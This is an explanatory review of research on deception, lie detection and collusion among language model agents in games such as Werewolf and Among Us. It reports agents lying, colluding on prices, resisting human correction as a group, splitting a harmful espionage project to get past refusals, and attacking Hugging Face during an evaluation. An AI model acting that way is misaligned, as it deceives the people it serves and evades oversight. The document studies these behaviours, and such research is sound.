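# Deception and collusion among language model agents with conflicting goals, and how well agents detect each other's lies

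## How agents with conflicting goals are studied, and what counts as lying, detecting and colluding

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of events so far, writes a message or chooses an action, and reads the result. These agents increasingly work alongside other agents, some of which serve different users or companies. Since 2023, researchers have studied such encounters by placing several agents in one game, market or codebase, giving them conflicting goals, and recording who lies, who believes whom and who forms alliances.

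Several of these studies conclude that agents are better at deceiving their peers than at detecting their peers' deception. This claim, the detection gap, is based on counts of lies told and lies caught, which depend heavily on the rules of the game and on how the researchers define a lie.

### How several agents share one experiment

Each agent starts from a role prompt that sets out the rules, the agent's identity and what counts as winning. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which every agent was an instance of Llama 3.2. Each agent received its secret role, a description of its surroundings and a list of permitted actions. It returned a condensed memory of recent events, a trace of its thinking and one chosen action.

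Agents post public messages to a shared transcript, which every agent reads before it next speaks. Other information reaches only some of the agents. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which models play chess, poker and Werewolf. Its software attaches viewing permissions to every event and sends each agent only the events it is allowed to see. Some set-ups also have a private channel where allies can plan without the others seeing. At the end of a round, agents vote in a hidden-role game or post prices in a simulated market.

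Before sending a public message, agents also write private reasoning that researchers can read but the other agents cannot. This is the most direct evidence these studies have of what an agent intends, but it is imperfect because the agent knows the text is recorded and may deceive without stating so there. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) asks every agent for its private thoughts but does not use them in scoring.

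Agents' goals usually conflict because of the roles they are assigned. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, keep the usual roles of Werewolf but secretly give one player a different aim, such as its own survival or the defeat of its own team. In economic games, the payoffs alone create the conflict, so no secret assignment is needed. Researchers also choose whether all agents run the same model (self-play) or different models face each other (cross-play).

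### From Hoodwinked to larger games

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) built an early experiment of this kind around a text game. The players start in a locked house and search its rooms for a key. One of them, the killer, looks like everyone else but has instructions to murder the rest. After every murder, the survivors each make one statement and then vote on whom to banish. The innocent players win by escaping or by banishing the killer.

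O'Gara ran the game with four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-3 Ada up to GPT-4. Killers denied their crimes and accused witnesses of framing them, but discussion still helped the innocent players overall. With GPT-3 Curie, the players banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% of games without it. Players who had not seen the murder benefited from hearing those who had. But Curie's eyewitnesses voted less accurately after a discussion, casting 70% of their votes for the killer, compared with 82% without one. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses voted correctly every time, with or without discussion.

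O'Gara also found that, with the innocent players' model held fixed, the more advanced of two killers was less likely to be banished in 18 of 24 comparisons. This was true of all 16 comparisons between a GPT-3 model and one of its successors, but only two of the eight that compared Curie with Ada or GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The result therefore looks more like one jump between generations of models than steady improvement, and it is based on 50 to 100 games per pairing.

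Researchers also turned to other hidden-role games, in which an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority that tries to vote it out. *AvalonBench* introduced Resistance Avalon, and *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) lists work on Among Us, murder mysteries and Jubensha, a Chinese genre of scripted mystery game. In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) used an eight-player version of Werewolf that later studies have adopted, and had the agents bid for the next turn to speak. The experiments have also grown larger, with Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues basing their Werewolf ratings on 31,472 games.

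### One night and one day of Werewolf

The eight players are two Werewolves, one Seer, one Doctor and four ordinary Villagers. The Werewolves know each other, but everyone else knows only their own role. The Seer, the Doctor and the Villagers form the Village team, which wins by exiling both Werewolves. The Werewolves win once they equal the Village team in number. The round below follows the Game Arena rules and uses invented names. Ana and Ben are the Werewolves, Cleo is the Seer, Dev is the Doctor, and Eli, Fay, Gus and Hana are Villagers.

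At night, players with special roles act in secret. Dev, the Doctor, protects Fay. A Doctor cannot protect itself, or the same player two nights in a row. Cleo investigates Ben and learns that Ben is a Werewolf. Ana votes to kill Gus, and Ben, who can see Ana's vote, agrees, so Gus dies. Nobody would have died if Ana and Ben had split their votes or if Dev had protected Gus.

In the morning the moderator announces that Gus is dead and was a Villager. The seven survivors speak in turn, for at most two rounds. Cleo must decide whether to name Ben as a Werewolf. Doing so could decide the day's vote, but it would also make Cleo the Werewolves' next victim, and Ben could reply by claiming to be the real Seer. The others could then only weigh one story against the other. After the discussion, all seven vote, one after another. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and the moderator reveals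 that player's role. If there is a tie, nobody leaves.

If the group wrongly exiles Eli, four members of the Village team face two Werewolves. The next night's kill leaves three, and a second wrong exile leaves two against two, which ends the game. The Village therefore loses after two wrong exiles unless the Doctor makes a save or a vote ties.

The outcome therefore depends on whether players believe true claims and reject false ones. Bailis and colleagues ran a simple simulation of 100,000 games, in which the Village won 1.2% of the time when nobody shared information. It won every time when the Seer announced any Werewolf it found and the others believed it.

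Rules differ between studies and affect the results. Fauchard and colleagues keep votes secret, never reveal the roles of the dead and let one Werewolf pick the victim alone. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats. The Village won 73.4% of games under standard rules, but only 56.7% after the researchers restricted the Doctor, stopped tied votes from eliminating anyone and rotated the order of speaking and voting. Comparing win rates across studies is therefore unreliable unless the rules match.

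Among Us works on the same principle, but players have more to do between meetings. Crewmates move around a map and complete tasks, while Impostors try to kill them unseen. A player who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion and a vote. Crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting every Impostor, and Impostors win when there are as many of them as Crewmates.

### What counts as a lie

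Three working definitions of deception are in use, and they can give different verdicts on the same message.

Under the *belief* definition, a statement is deceptive when the speaker believes it is false. Fauchard and colleagues adopt a version of this, defining deception as deliberately manipulating what others believe by communicating information one believes to be false, so an honest mistake does not count. Researchers cannot directly observe what a model believes, so they infer it from the model's private reasoning or from its answers in a neutral setting.

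Under the *promise* definition, an agent lies when it announces one move and then privately makes another, whatever it believes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, write this as *a*<sup>act</sup> ≠ *a*<sup>pub</sup>, where *a*<sup>act</sup> is the move an agent makes and *a*<sup>pub</sup> is the move it announced. Economists call such announcements cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and bind nobody.

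Under the *self-label* definition, a statement is deceptive if the speaker labels it so. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on the game Werewolf, each agent privately marks every public statement it makes as deceptive or not, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the promise and belief definitions of lying can give different verdicts. A player who volunteers gets nothing, while a player who holds back gets $1 if someone else volunteers and loses $5 if nobody does. Suppose an agent privately plans to volunteer, announces that it will, hears two others announce the same, and then holds back. It lied under the promise definition but not under the belief definition, because the announcement matched its plan at the time. If asked to label its announcement straight after making it, the agent would presumably have answered "honest".

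In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' private plans, public announcements and final moves over ten rounds of play. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, its private plan had already described the deception in only 4.5% of cases. In the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish, the figure was above 90%.

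A broken announcement also doesn't have to hurt anyone. In the same experiments, groups of five Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announcements in 98.4% of Diner's Dilemma trials by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 each on average. GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* defines a promise most loosely, counting announcements that the researchers assigned to the agents so that every model would face the same temptations. Nine models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average, and most models' reasoning usually gave no sign that they knew they were breaking a promise. The experiment is a reasonable test of whether a model treats a stated commitment as binding, but weak evidence of an intent to deceive.

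Self-labels can also overcount deception. The Villagers in WOLF, who have no hidden allegiance, marked 107 of their own 150 statements as deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out.

Studies disagree about what counts as deception, largely because they treat silence differently. In Four Bridges, one of four agents knows which of four rooms is deadly. Casey and colleagues call that agent deceptive if it neither shares the warning nor uses it to help the others, and by this standard 73% of runs contained deception. They placed only one run in 392 in their category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, but each run gets a single category, so other runs may also contain false statements. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses a narrower definition and counts only claims that the record contradicts. It leaves out assertions that nobody can verify,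 so its count understates how often agents make things up.

Agarwal and colleagues also sort deception into four types. Ben's options on the morning after Gus's death illustrate them:

- **Omission** withholds something relevant. Ben goes through the players one by one and leaves out what the night revealed about Ana.
- **Distortion** bends a true fact. Eli paused before answering a question, and Ben describes this as a refusal to answer.
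- **Misdirection** moves attention elsewhere. When Fay asks about Ben's vote, Ben remarks on how quiet Hana has been.
- **Fabrication** invents. Ben claims to be the Seer and to have found that Cleo is a Werewolf.

Milkowski and Weninger instead use three strategies from interpersonal deception theory, which describes how people deceive each other in conversation. Concealment and falsification correspond roughly to omission and fabrication. Equivocation, vague or hedged talk that the speaker can later disown, has no exact counterpart among the four types.

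### Scoring a lie detector

A listener can judge whether a statement is deceptive or whether a player is a Werewolf. A judgement about a player can be checked against the role recorded in the game's software, but a judgement about a statement is only as certain as the definition of deception it relies on. The two judgements can also differ, because a Werewolf says many true things.

In a made-up example, a listener gives each of ten statements a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and accuses the speaker whenever the score is 0.5 or higher.

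| Statement | Suspicion | Accusation? | Really deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.45 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.40 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.30 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 0.20 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.15 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.10 | No | No |

The base rate is the share of statements that are deceptive, here 3 in 10. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right. The listener caught two lies and accepted five truthful statements, so its accuracy is 7 in 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of accusations that are right, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of lies caught, here 2 of 3, or 67%.

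A poor detector can still have high accuracy. A listener who never accused anyone would also score 70% on this table but would catch no lies. One who accused every speaker would have perfect recall and a precision of 30%, which is the base rate. A precision of 70% is therefore impressive when one statement in ten is a lie, but no better than accusing everyone when seven in ten are. Judgements about players also need to be compared with the base rate. On the first day of the game above, a Villager who accused one of the six other survivors at random would pick a Werewolf a third of the time.

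Accuracy, precision and recall also depend on the cut-off, which was 0.5 here. Researchers therefore try every possible cut-off and plot recall against the share of truthful statements wrongly flagged as lies, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truthful statement. The table has three lies and seven truthful statements, which make 21 pairs. Among the lies, statement 1 scores higher than all seven truthful statements, statement 3 higher than six and statement 7 higher than three. That makes 16 of 21 pairs, an area of 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

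### Collusion and assigned teamwork

Collusion is coordination among some agents for their own benefit and against the interest of the wider group, the customer or the operator. Two agents that set prices for rival shops collude explicitly if one messages the other to propose that both charge $12 and the other agrees. They collude tacitly if, without exchanging messages, each follows the other's posted price upwards and answers any cut with a cut of its own, until both settle above the price that competition would produce. Tacit collusion is harder to prove, because two shops may also charge the same price for innocent reasons, such as a shared rise in costs.

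The researchers told the Werewolves who their partner was and gave them a joint goal, and Game Arena's instructions place the team's victory above the individual's survival. When two Werewolves agree on a victim, their teamwork is evidence that agents can carry out a joint plan against a group. Testing whether they would form one unasked requires an experiment that assigns no allies. Coordination also counts as collusion only if it harms someone outside the group. The five Llama agents that all ordered the cheap dish were not colluding, because each came out ahead and there was nobody else to harm.

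## Four views of what the experiments show

Some researchers think language models are learning to lie faster than they are learning to catch lies, while others doubt that the games in these experiments measure either skill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats misplaced trust as a problem that institutions could correct, as they do among people. Other researchers worry less about lies between agents than about what a group of agents might do together.

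### Deception improves faster than detection

In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) compared three models in self-play, using a game much like Werewolf. GPT-4o agents survived far more often as traitors than agents running the other two models, but they voted for traitors far less often when they were honest players. Curvo concluded that deception skills "may scale faster than detection abilities".

This inference depends on self-play, where the same model plays both the liars and the listeners, so both sides improve when the model does. If lying and detecting lies improved at the same pace, the balance between the two sides should stay roughly the same, so a shift towards the liars suggests that lying improved more. Curvo thinks the likely cause is skill at generating language, which makes a speaker more persuasive. That skill doesn't necessarily make the model better at judging what others write.

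Agarwal and colleagues adopted Curvo's suggestion as the guiding hypothesis of WOLF. In their account, progress leaves models "simultaneously persuasive yet vulnerable". If they are right, upgrading to a stronger model would not protect an agent from its peers. If an operator upgraded every agent in a market, their ability to detect lies would improve less than their ability to tell them.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested 18 models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviours more likely, were much better at producing deception than at detecting it. They link this gap to how developers train models.

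In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 essay, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that we should expect models to lie more as they become more capable. In his account, models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards models for reaching goals and for pleasing human raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive. A larger model trained for longer is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, including lies.

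This argument does not explain why agents should be worse at detecting lies than at telling them. By the same logic, a model rewarded for catching lies should get better at catching them. The difference would have to come from what developers reward, and most agents learn to carry out requests and get little practice dealing with dishonest sources.

The evidence that the gap is widening is also weaker than the evidence that it exists. Curvo ran ten games per model and calls the findings preliminary. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare weaker models with stronger ones, so their games can show a gap at one point in time but not whether it is growing.

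### Winning a game is different from deceiving someone

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that a game's result reveals little about who deceived whom, a problem the paper calls outcome confounding. An Impostor in Among Us can win by staying out of sight, by timing its kills well or because the Crewmates blunder, and none of this requires anyone to believe a lie. Crewmates can also eject an Impostor through lucky votes.

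The same problem arises in the Werewolf game described earlier. If Ben survives the day's vote, Ben may have told a good story, or the others may have believed a poor one. Cleo, the Seer, may also have kept quiet about Ben's role or explained it unconvincingly.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, express this mixture of skills as a formula. They reduced the game Mafia to a single exchange between a mafioso, a detective and a villager, and found that the following equation predicts how often the mafia wins:

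logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *p* is the mafia's win rate and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The mafioso's skill at deception is *m*, the detective's skill at disclosing the truth is *d*, and the villager's skill at detection is *v*. A win rate of 73% fits *v* = 1 with *m* − *d* = 1 and *v* = 2 with *m* − *d* = 0.5 equally well. One win rate is therefore not enough to tell whether the mafioso was good at deception, the detective was weak or the villager judged badly. Separating the three skills requires games in which different models take different roles.

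Mirakhor's solution was to ask agents whom they suspected before and after each discussion. Larger models were better at identifying Impostors but no better at deceiving. On average, every model's Impostors were under more suspicion after discussions than before. These results are the reverse of the trend that Curvo proposed, so the disagreement goes beyond measurement.

Milkowski and Weninger found that the Impostors in their games mostly gave vague answers and seldom made false statements, and that the amount of deception did not predict who won. They interpret the deception as defensive, a way to stay credible under suspicion. They cite the detection gap as an earlier finding and do not dispute it. They tested only one model.

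A defender of Curvo could reply that both studies used Among Us, where either side can win without persuading anyone. In Werewolf and The Traitors, the majority can win only by voting out the right players, so persuasion should matter more. Evidence that lies rarely decide games of Among Us may not apply to Werewolf or The Traitors.

### Misplaced trust needs institutions

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, describes gullibility as half of a larger problem. An agent can go wrong by trusting an unreliable source or by ignoring the one colleague who knows the decisive fact. The team tested Claude models for both failures. Newer models were better at noticing when a dishonest source contradicted honest ones, but most groups of agents did badly when the right answer depended on facts that only some members held.

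Making agents more suspicious would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. Agents need calibrated trust, based on how reliable each source is. Anthropic reports that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but the models lacked a tendency to act on that knowledge unprompted. Hidden-role games do not test this tendency well, because their rules warn every player that liars are present. In Anthropic's lie-detection test, nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

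People calibrate their trust partly through institutions. A trader who cheats risks losing a good reputation. Courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the case, but they also protect a lone witness. In peer review, an editor can weigh an author's claims against a dissenting reviewer's. Anthropic argues that such arrangements change what people gain by lying and help correct both excessive trust and excessive doubt, without making individuals better judges of truth.

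Agents do not yet have reputation systems. If an agent lies to a buyer it will never meet again, and no later buyer hears of it, the agent faces no consequences. A reputation system might record which sellers' claims proved false and show that record to the next buyer. Buyers would then not need to catch every lie themselves, so their failures to detect lies would do less damage.

However, reputation works only if a liar cannot easily change its name. Anthropic points out that agents can be copied or repurposed at will, and an agent with a bad record might return as a newcomer, so human institutions may not transfer directly to agents. Anthropic presents how to redesign them as an open problem, and its experiments measured the failures but did not test any such remedy.

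### Agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that many safety properties do not carry over from single agents to groups. Anderson quotes a warning by Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

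The argument is that a group of agents may lack a good property that all its members have, or have a bad property that none of them has. As an example of the first, Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents which each accept human correction can resist it as a group. The second may happen when a harmful project is split into harmless-looking pieces. Agents that refuse harmful requests may still complete one piece each, so the group completes the project without any member having agreed to it. Anderson notes that a hacking group used Claude agents in this way in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Checking each agent separately can miss such a project, because the harm is visible only in the combined work.

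Collusion over prices is a simpler case. Anthropic gave each of several agents in a simulated market an ordinary instruction, to maximise one shop's profit, and they colluded tacitly by matching one another's prices. They did not need to lie to each other, so better lie detection would not have protected the customers.

Anderson also expects agents to fail together. Copies of one model tend to react alike to the same situation, so whatever leads one copy to misbehave may lead many others to do the same. Agents can also influence each other. OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Bengio adds that agents with overlapping goals have an incentive to communicate and collaborate, because this helps each agent get what its training rewarded.

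Anderson's most speculative claim is that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. If monitors or accidents sometimes break up groups, the most persistent ones will survive. Anderson concedes that the Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence for this claim, because those agents sought nothing more ambitious than the answers to their evaluation.

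The incident is also an imperfect test of whether groups make agents worse. The agents that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring and was using models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests.

Protecting agents from each other can also backfire. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie and form cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed the behavior partly to this training and partly to training on business tasks. Anderson concludes that developers must balance several aims, because an agent that resists manipulation may also resist correction, and one that cooperates readily may also collude.

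### Where the views agree and where they part

These views are largely compatible. Milkowski and Weninger accept that a detection gap exists but find that deception had little effect on the outcomes of their games. Anthropic's results suggest that each new model is somewhat better at catching lies than the last, but today's agents could still be poor at it. The concern about groups does not depend on a detection gap, since agents can collude without lying to one another. Anthropic agrees with Anderson that making each agent more intelligent or better aligned does not by itself make a group coordinate well.

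The remedies are harder to reconcile. Anthropic wants agents to know when to trust a peer, which would help them share information and settle conflicts, but the same ability could help colluding agents keep cooperating.

The views part on six questions:

1. **Do the games measure lying and lie detection separately?** Curvo treats survival and votes as evidence of the two skills. Mirakhor argues that an Impostor's success in a game cannot serve as a measure of deception.
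2. **How good are the agents' lies?** Curvo and Agarwal and colleagues describe persuasive liars. Mirakhor found that Impostors usually attracted suspicion by the end of a discussion, and Milkowski and Weninger found that they mostly hedged.
3. **Why do agents miss their peers' lies?** Curvo's explanation centres on the persuasiveness of the speaker. Anthropic's centres on the listener, which has had little exposure to dishonest sources.
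4. **Does lie detection improve as models do?** Mirakhor and Anthropic both report that it does. Curvo found that GPT-4o did worse than the other two models, and Agarwal and colleagues expect detection to fall behind deception even if both improve.
5. **Do agents deceive and collude without being told to?** A Werewolf's instructions require it to mislead others. Bengio and Anderson think that ordinary training to pursue goals can produce similar behaviour unasked.
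6. **What do the simulations show about deployed agents?** Anderson relies mainly on real incidents, some of them in unusual test conditions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly than the identical copies in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run different models.

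## Do the games measure lying and lie detection separately?

The suggestion that lying improves faster than lie detection comes from thirty games that Curvo ran, ten each with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. In each game, one model played all ten agents, with three traitors who knew one another and seven faithful agents who knew only how many traitors there were. The rules for killing, voting and winning were much like Werewolf's, but no agent had a special role such as the Seer.

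The traitors were prompted to deceive and avoid detection, and the faithful were prompted to communicate honestly and find the traitors. The games could therefore measure how well each model lied when instructed to, but not whether it would lie without being instructed.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traitors who survived | 33% | 33% | 93% |
| Faithful agents' votes that named a traitor | 56% | 55% | 10% |
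| Faithful agents who survived | 31% | 29% | 40% |

Curvo measures deception by the survival of traitors and detection by the votes of the faithful. But traitors leave the game only when enough voters name them, so the two measures largely reflect the same outcome. If GPT-4o's traitors were simply more persuasive, as Curvo suspects, the 10% is evidence of skilled lying, and treating it as evidence of weak detection too would count it twice.

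Curvo's other measures do little to separate lying from lie detection. One counts how often a lone faithful agent recognised a traitor before the group agreed, and the three models barely differed: 11% for DeepSeek-V3, 16% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for GPT-4o. Another measures how often traitors got faithful agents eliminated, which was 100% for every model.

### Votes that were worse than guesses

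After the first night, nine agents remain, three of them traitors. A faithful agent who votes at random among the other eight picks a traitor 37.5% of the time. If the group exiles a faithful agent and the traitors then kill another, a faithful agent who votes at random among the remaining six others picks a traitor half the time.

GPT-4o's faithful agents did far worse than that. Curvo's published averages and spreads fit only one pattern of results, in which the traitors won all ten games, losing nobody in eight and one member in each of the other two. When the traitors lose nobody, six faithful agents vote on the first day and four on the second, and random votes would name a traitor 42.5% of the time. GPT-4o's faithful agents scored 10%, and bad luck cannot explain this because the score varied little from game to game.

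Something in the discussion must therefore have steered them towards innocent players, possibly persuasion by the traitors. The traitors also always voted as a bloc, but they did so with all three models, so bloc voting alone cannot explain why GPT-4o was different.

Another possible explanation is that the listeners, all copies of the same model, fell for the same irrelevant cue. *Carrot-Parsnip*, a write-up of a very simple hidden-role game for language models, reports that in early testing models tended to suspect whoever spoke last in the first round. A cue unrelated to the roles would mislead the group in some games and help it in others, so a score as low as 10% would require a cue that pointed away from traitors. This could happen if GPT-4o sounded confident as a traitor with a plan to hide and hesitant as an honest player with nothing to go on. Traitors would then survive partly because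 of how honest GPT-4o agents talk.

A simple test would be to show the GPT-4o transcripts to DeepSeek-V3 and ask it to vote. A score near 10% would mean that the conversation was misleading, while a score near 55% would mean that GPT-4o had judged it poorly. Curvo's software allows different models to play in the same game, but the published runs did not mix models.

Ten games are too few to show firmly that the other two models voted better than chance. Both scored about 55%, with a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points from game to game. Random votes would have been right between a quarter and half of the time, depending on how many players of each kind were left.

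The claim about scaling also depends on GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 produced almost identical results, although they differ greatly in size, and DeepSeek-V3 was released after GPT-4o. Without GPT-4o there is no trend, and the results of one unusual model are not enough to show that one skill grows faster than another.

### What self-play leaves out

Suppose researchers test two models, A and B, in self-play and record how often each one fools a copy of itself. A succeeds 90% of the time and B 35% of the time. These figures are invented, but they resemble Curvo's survival rates. Two very different pairs of models could produce these results.

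In the first pair, only lying skill differs:

| Liar | Listener is A | Listener is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% |
| B | 35% | 35% |

In the second pair, only detection differs:

| Liar | Listener is A | Listener is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 35% |
| B | 90% | 35% |

Self-play fills in only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which is the same in both tables. The tables differ in the cells where A lies to B and B lies to A. This matters to anyone who uses these models, because other people's agents need protection from A if the first table is right, but if the second is right, A is no better a liar than B and itself needs protection.

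In *SocialGym* (2026), a collection of multi-agent games for testing social intelligence, GPT-5-mini's Werewolves won 37% of games when the model played every seat in Werewolf, while GPT-4o-mini's won 77% under the same conditions. This difference doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is the better liar, because GPT-5-mini's Werewolves won 89% of games against the other models in the tournament. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5-mini is also strong on the Village team, so its Werewolves face harder opponents when they play against copies of the same model.

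A self-play win rate also depends on how the rules balance the two sides, so it doesn't show on its own how well a model deceives. Chameleon and Undercover are both party games about a secret word. In self-play, the same five models' hidden players won between 92% and 100% of Chameleon games but between 0% and 17% of Undercover games.

### WOLF and its labels

Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by scoring single statements instead of wins. In WOLF, the other players judge whether each self-labelled statement was deceptive and give it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Each listener keeps a running score for every player, giving the newest judgement a weight of 0.7 and the previous running score 0.3. If a listener's running score for Ben is 0.4 and it gives his latest remark 0.9, his running score rises to 0.75.

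The Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games and the Village won 10, with no winner in the rest. Agarwal and colleagues report that listeners judged statements with 52% accuracy, 72% precision and 48% recall, and conclude that agents detect lies only moderately well. The counts they publish give different figures:

| | Speaker says "deceptive" | Speaker says "honest" |
|---|---|---|
| Listener says "deceptive" | 702 | 213 |
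| Listener says "honest" | 526 | 270 |

Accuracy was 57% (972 of 1,711 judgements), precision was 77% (702 of 915), and recall was 57% (702 of 1,228). Agarwal and colleagues may have averaged over games instead of pooling all the judgements, but the precision and recall they give for each role match the pooled counts.

The corrected figures are higher but still poor given the base rate. Speakers labelled the statement deceptive in 72% of these cases, so a listener who always answered "deceptive" would have had 72% precision, only five points below the actual 77%. About a quarter of the judgements came from Werewolves, who know their partner's role, but leaving them out changes little.

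The listeners labeled 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of honest ones as deceptive, so they had some ability to detect lies. This is a fairer test than comparing their accuracy with a rule of always answering "deceptive", because nobody told them how common deception would be. Their ability was slight, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.55 and 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues also computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, for which lower is better. The listeners scored between 0.26 and 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every statement a 0.5 probability of being deceptive.

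The labels are a more serious problem than the arithmetic. The speaker's own label counts as the truth, and honest players called their statements deceptive about as often as Werewolves did. Werewolves called 76% of their statements deceptive, Seers 74%, Villagers 71% and Doctors 69%. WOLF's scoring therefore penalises spotting Werewolves, the skill that wins the game. A listener who accused every Werewolf of lying each time it spoke, and never accused anyone else, would catch only 56 of the 235 statements labelled deceptive and have an accuracy of 39%.

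Its suspicion scores are a better guide to whether players found their opponents, since the game's software records the roles. By the end of the game, Villagers were slightly less suspicious of Werewolves (46% on average) than of their most valuable allies, the Seer (54%) and the Doctor (52%). Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Seer and the Doctor have reason to hold back what they know, which makes them look evasive. They also report that suspicion of Werewolves rose from 52% to 62% over the rounds while suspicion of Villagers and Doctors stayed near 45%, which is hard to reconcile with the Villagers' figures.

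The data have other inconsistencies:

- The abstract gives 7,320 statements, but the counts for each role add up to 324. Agarwal and colleagues report an average of 32.4 analysed statements per game, which would make 3,240 over 100 games. A total of 324 fits ten games.
- The headline figure is that Werewolves deceived in 31% of turns. The counts by role show 56 deceptive statements out of 74, or 76%.
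- A breakdown by type of lie covers 710 statements, and speakers called 60% of them honest. In the counts by role, they called only 27% honest.

In the breakdown by type, an average of 57.5% of listeners flagged an omission and only 40% flagged a fabrication. This also contradicts the conclusion Agarwal and colleagues draw from it, that omissions tend to go unnoticed while listeners catch fabrications more reliably. Listeners flagged honest statements 51% of the time, more than the 48% average for all deceptive statements. They did worse than chance by these averages, but a little better than chance by the count of 1,711 judgements.

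WOLF is therefore reasonable evidence that its listeners were poor at guessing how speakers would label their own statements. It is weak evidence of a gap between lying and detection skill, because it counts how often speakers admitted to deception but doesn't measure how well they lied. Agarwal and colleagues have released their logs, so someone could rescore the listeners against the players' roles.

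### Tournaments with swapped roles

Cross-play fills in the missing cells of the tables. *Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* proposes a tournament based on the party game Two Truths and One Lie. One model writes three statements and another has to pick out the lie, then they switch roles. Every model gets a LieScore for how hard its lies are to detect and a DetectScore for how reliably it finds the lies of others. Exactly one of the three statements is always false, so random guessing would give a DetectScore of 33%, and there is no dispute about which statement is the lie.

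Preliminary runs with several open models produced a table of which models fool which and a ranking of the models. These runs demonstrate the method but do not settle whether models lie better than they detect lies. The game also tests something narrower than Werewolf does. A model that knows the facts can spot a false statement without considering the speaker's behavior, so the DetectScore may largely reflect knowledge. In Werewolf, a listener cannot use memorized facts to spot a false claim about what a player did last night.

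When few models take part, the scoring can also make a better liar look like a better detector, because no model judges its own lies. In the first invented pair, A lies better than B, and both detect lies equally well. A fools B 90% of the time, and B fools A 35% of the time. A looks like the better detector because it catches 65% of B's lies while B catches 10% of A's, but A never has to judge its own, more convincing lies. The distortion shrinks as more models join, because each model then judges nearly the same set of liars.

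*Carrot-Parsnip* used a similar round robin with a hidden-role game. Five agents talk for three rounds and then vote. One is the Parsnip, who wins by surviving the vote, and the other four are Carrots, whose only evidence is the conversation. If the Carrots always agreed on a random player, they would win 20% of games. In 250 games of GPT-4o-mini against itself, they won 25%, which would happen by chance less than 3% of the time.

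Five inexpensive models then played 50 games in each role, 40 of them against other models:

| Model | Wins as Carrots | Wins as Parsnip |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 76% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22% | 50% |

(The original table has its column headings the other way round, but the discussion around it and GPT-4o-mini's 25% in the earlier run both fit this version.)

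Grok won three times as many games as GPT-4o-mini when it had to find the liar, but the two models won almost the same number when they had to lie. Curvo found the reverse pattern in GPT-4o. With 50 games per cell, the differences among the Parsnips are mostly within the range of chance, while Grok's lead as a detector is far outside it.

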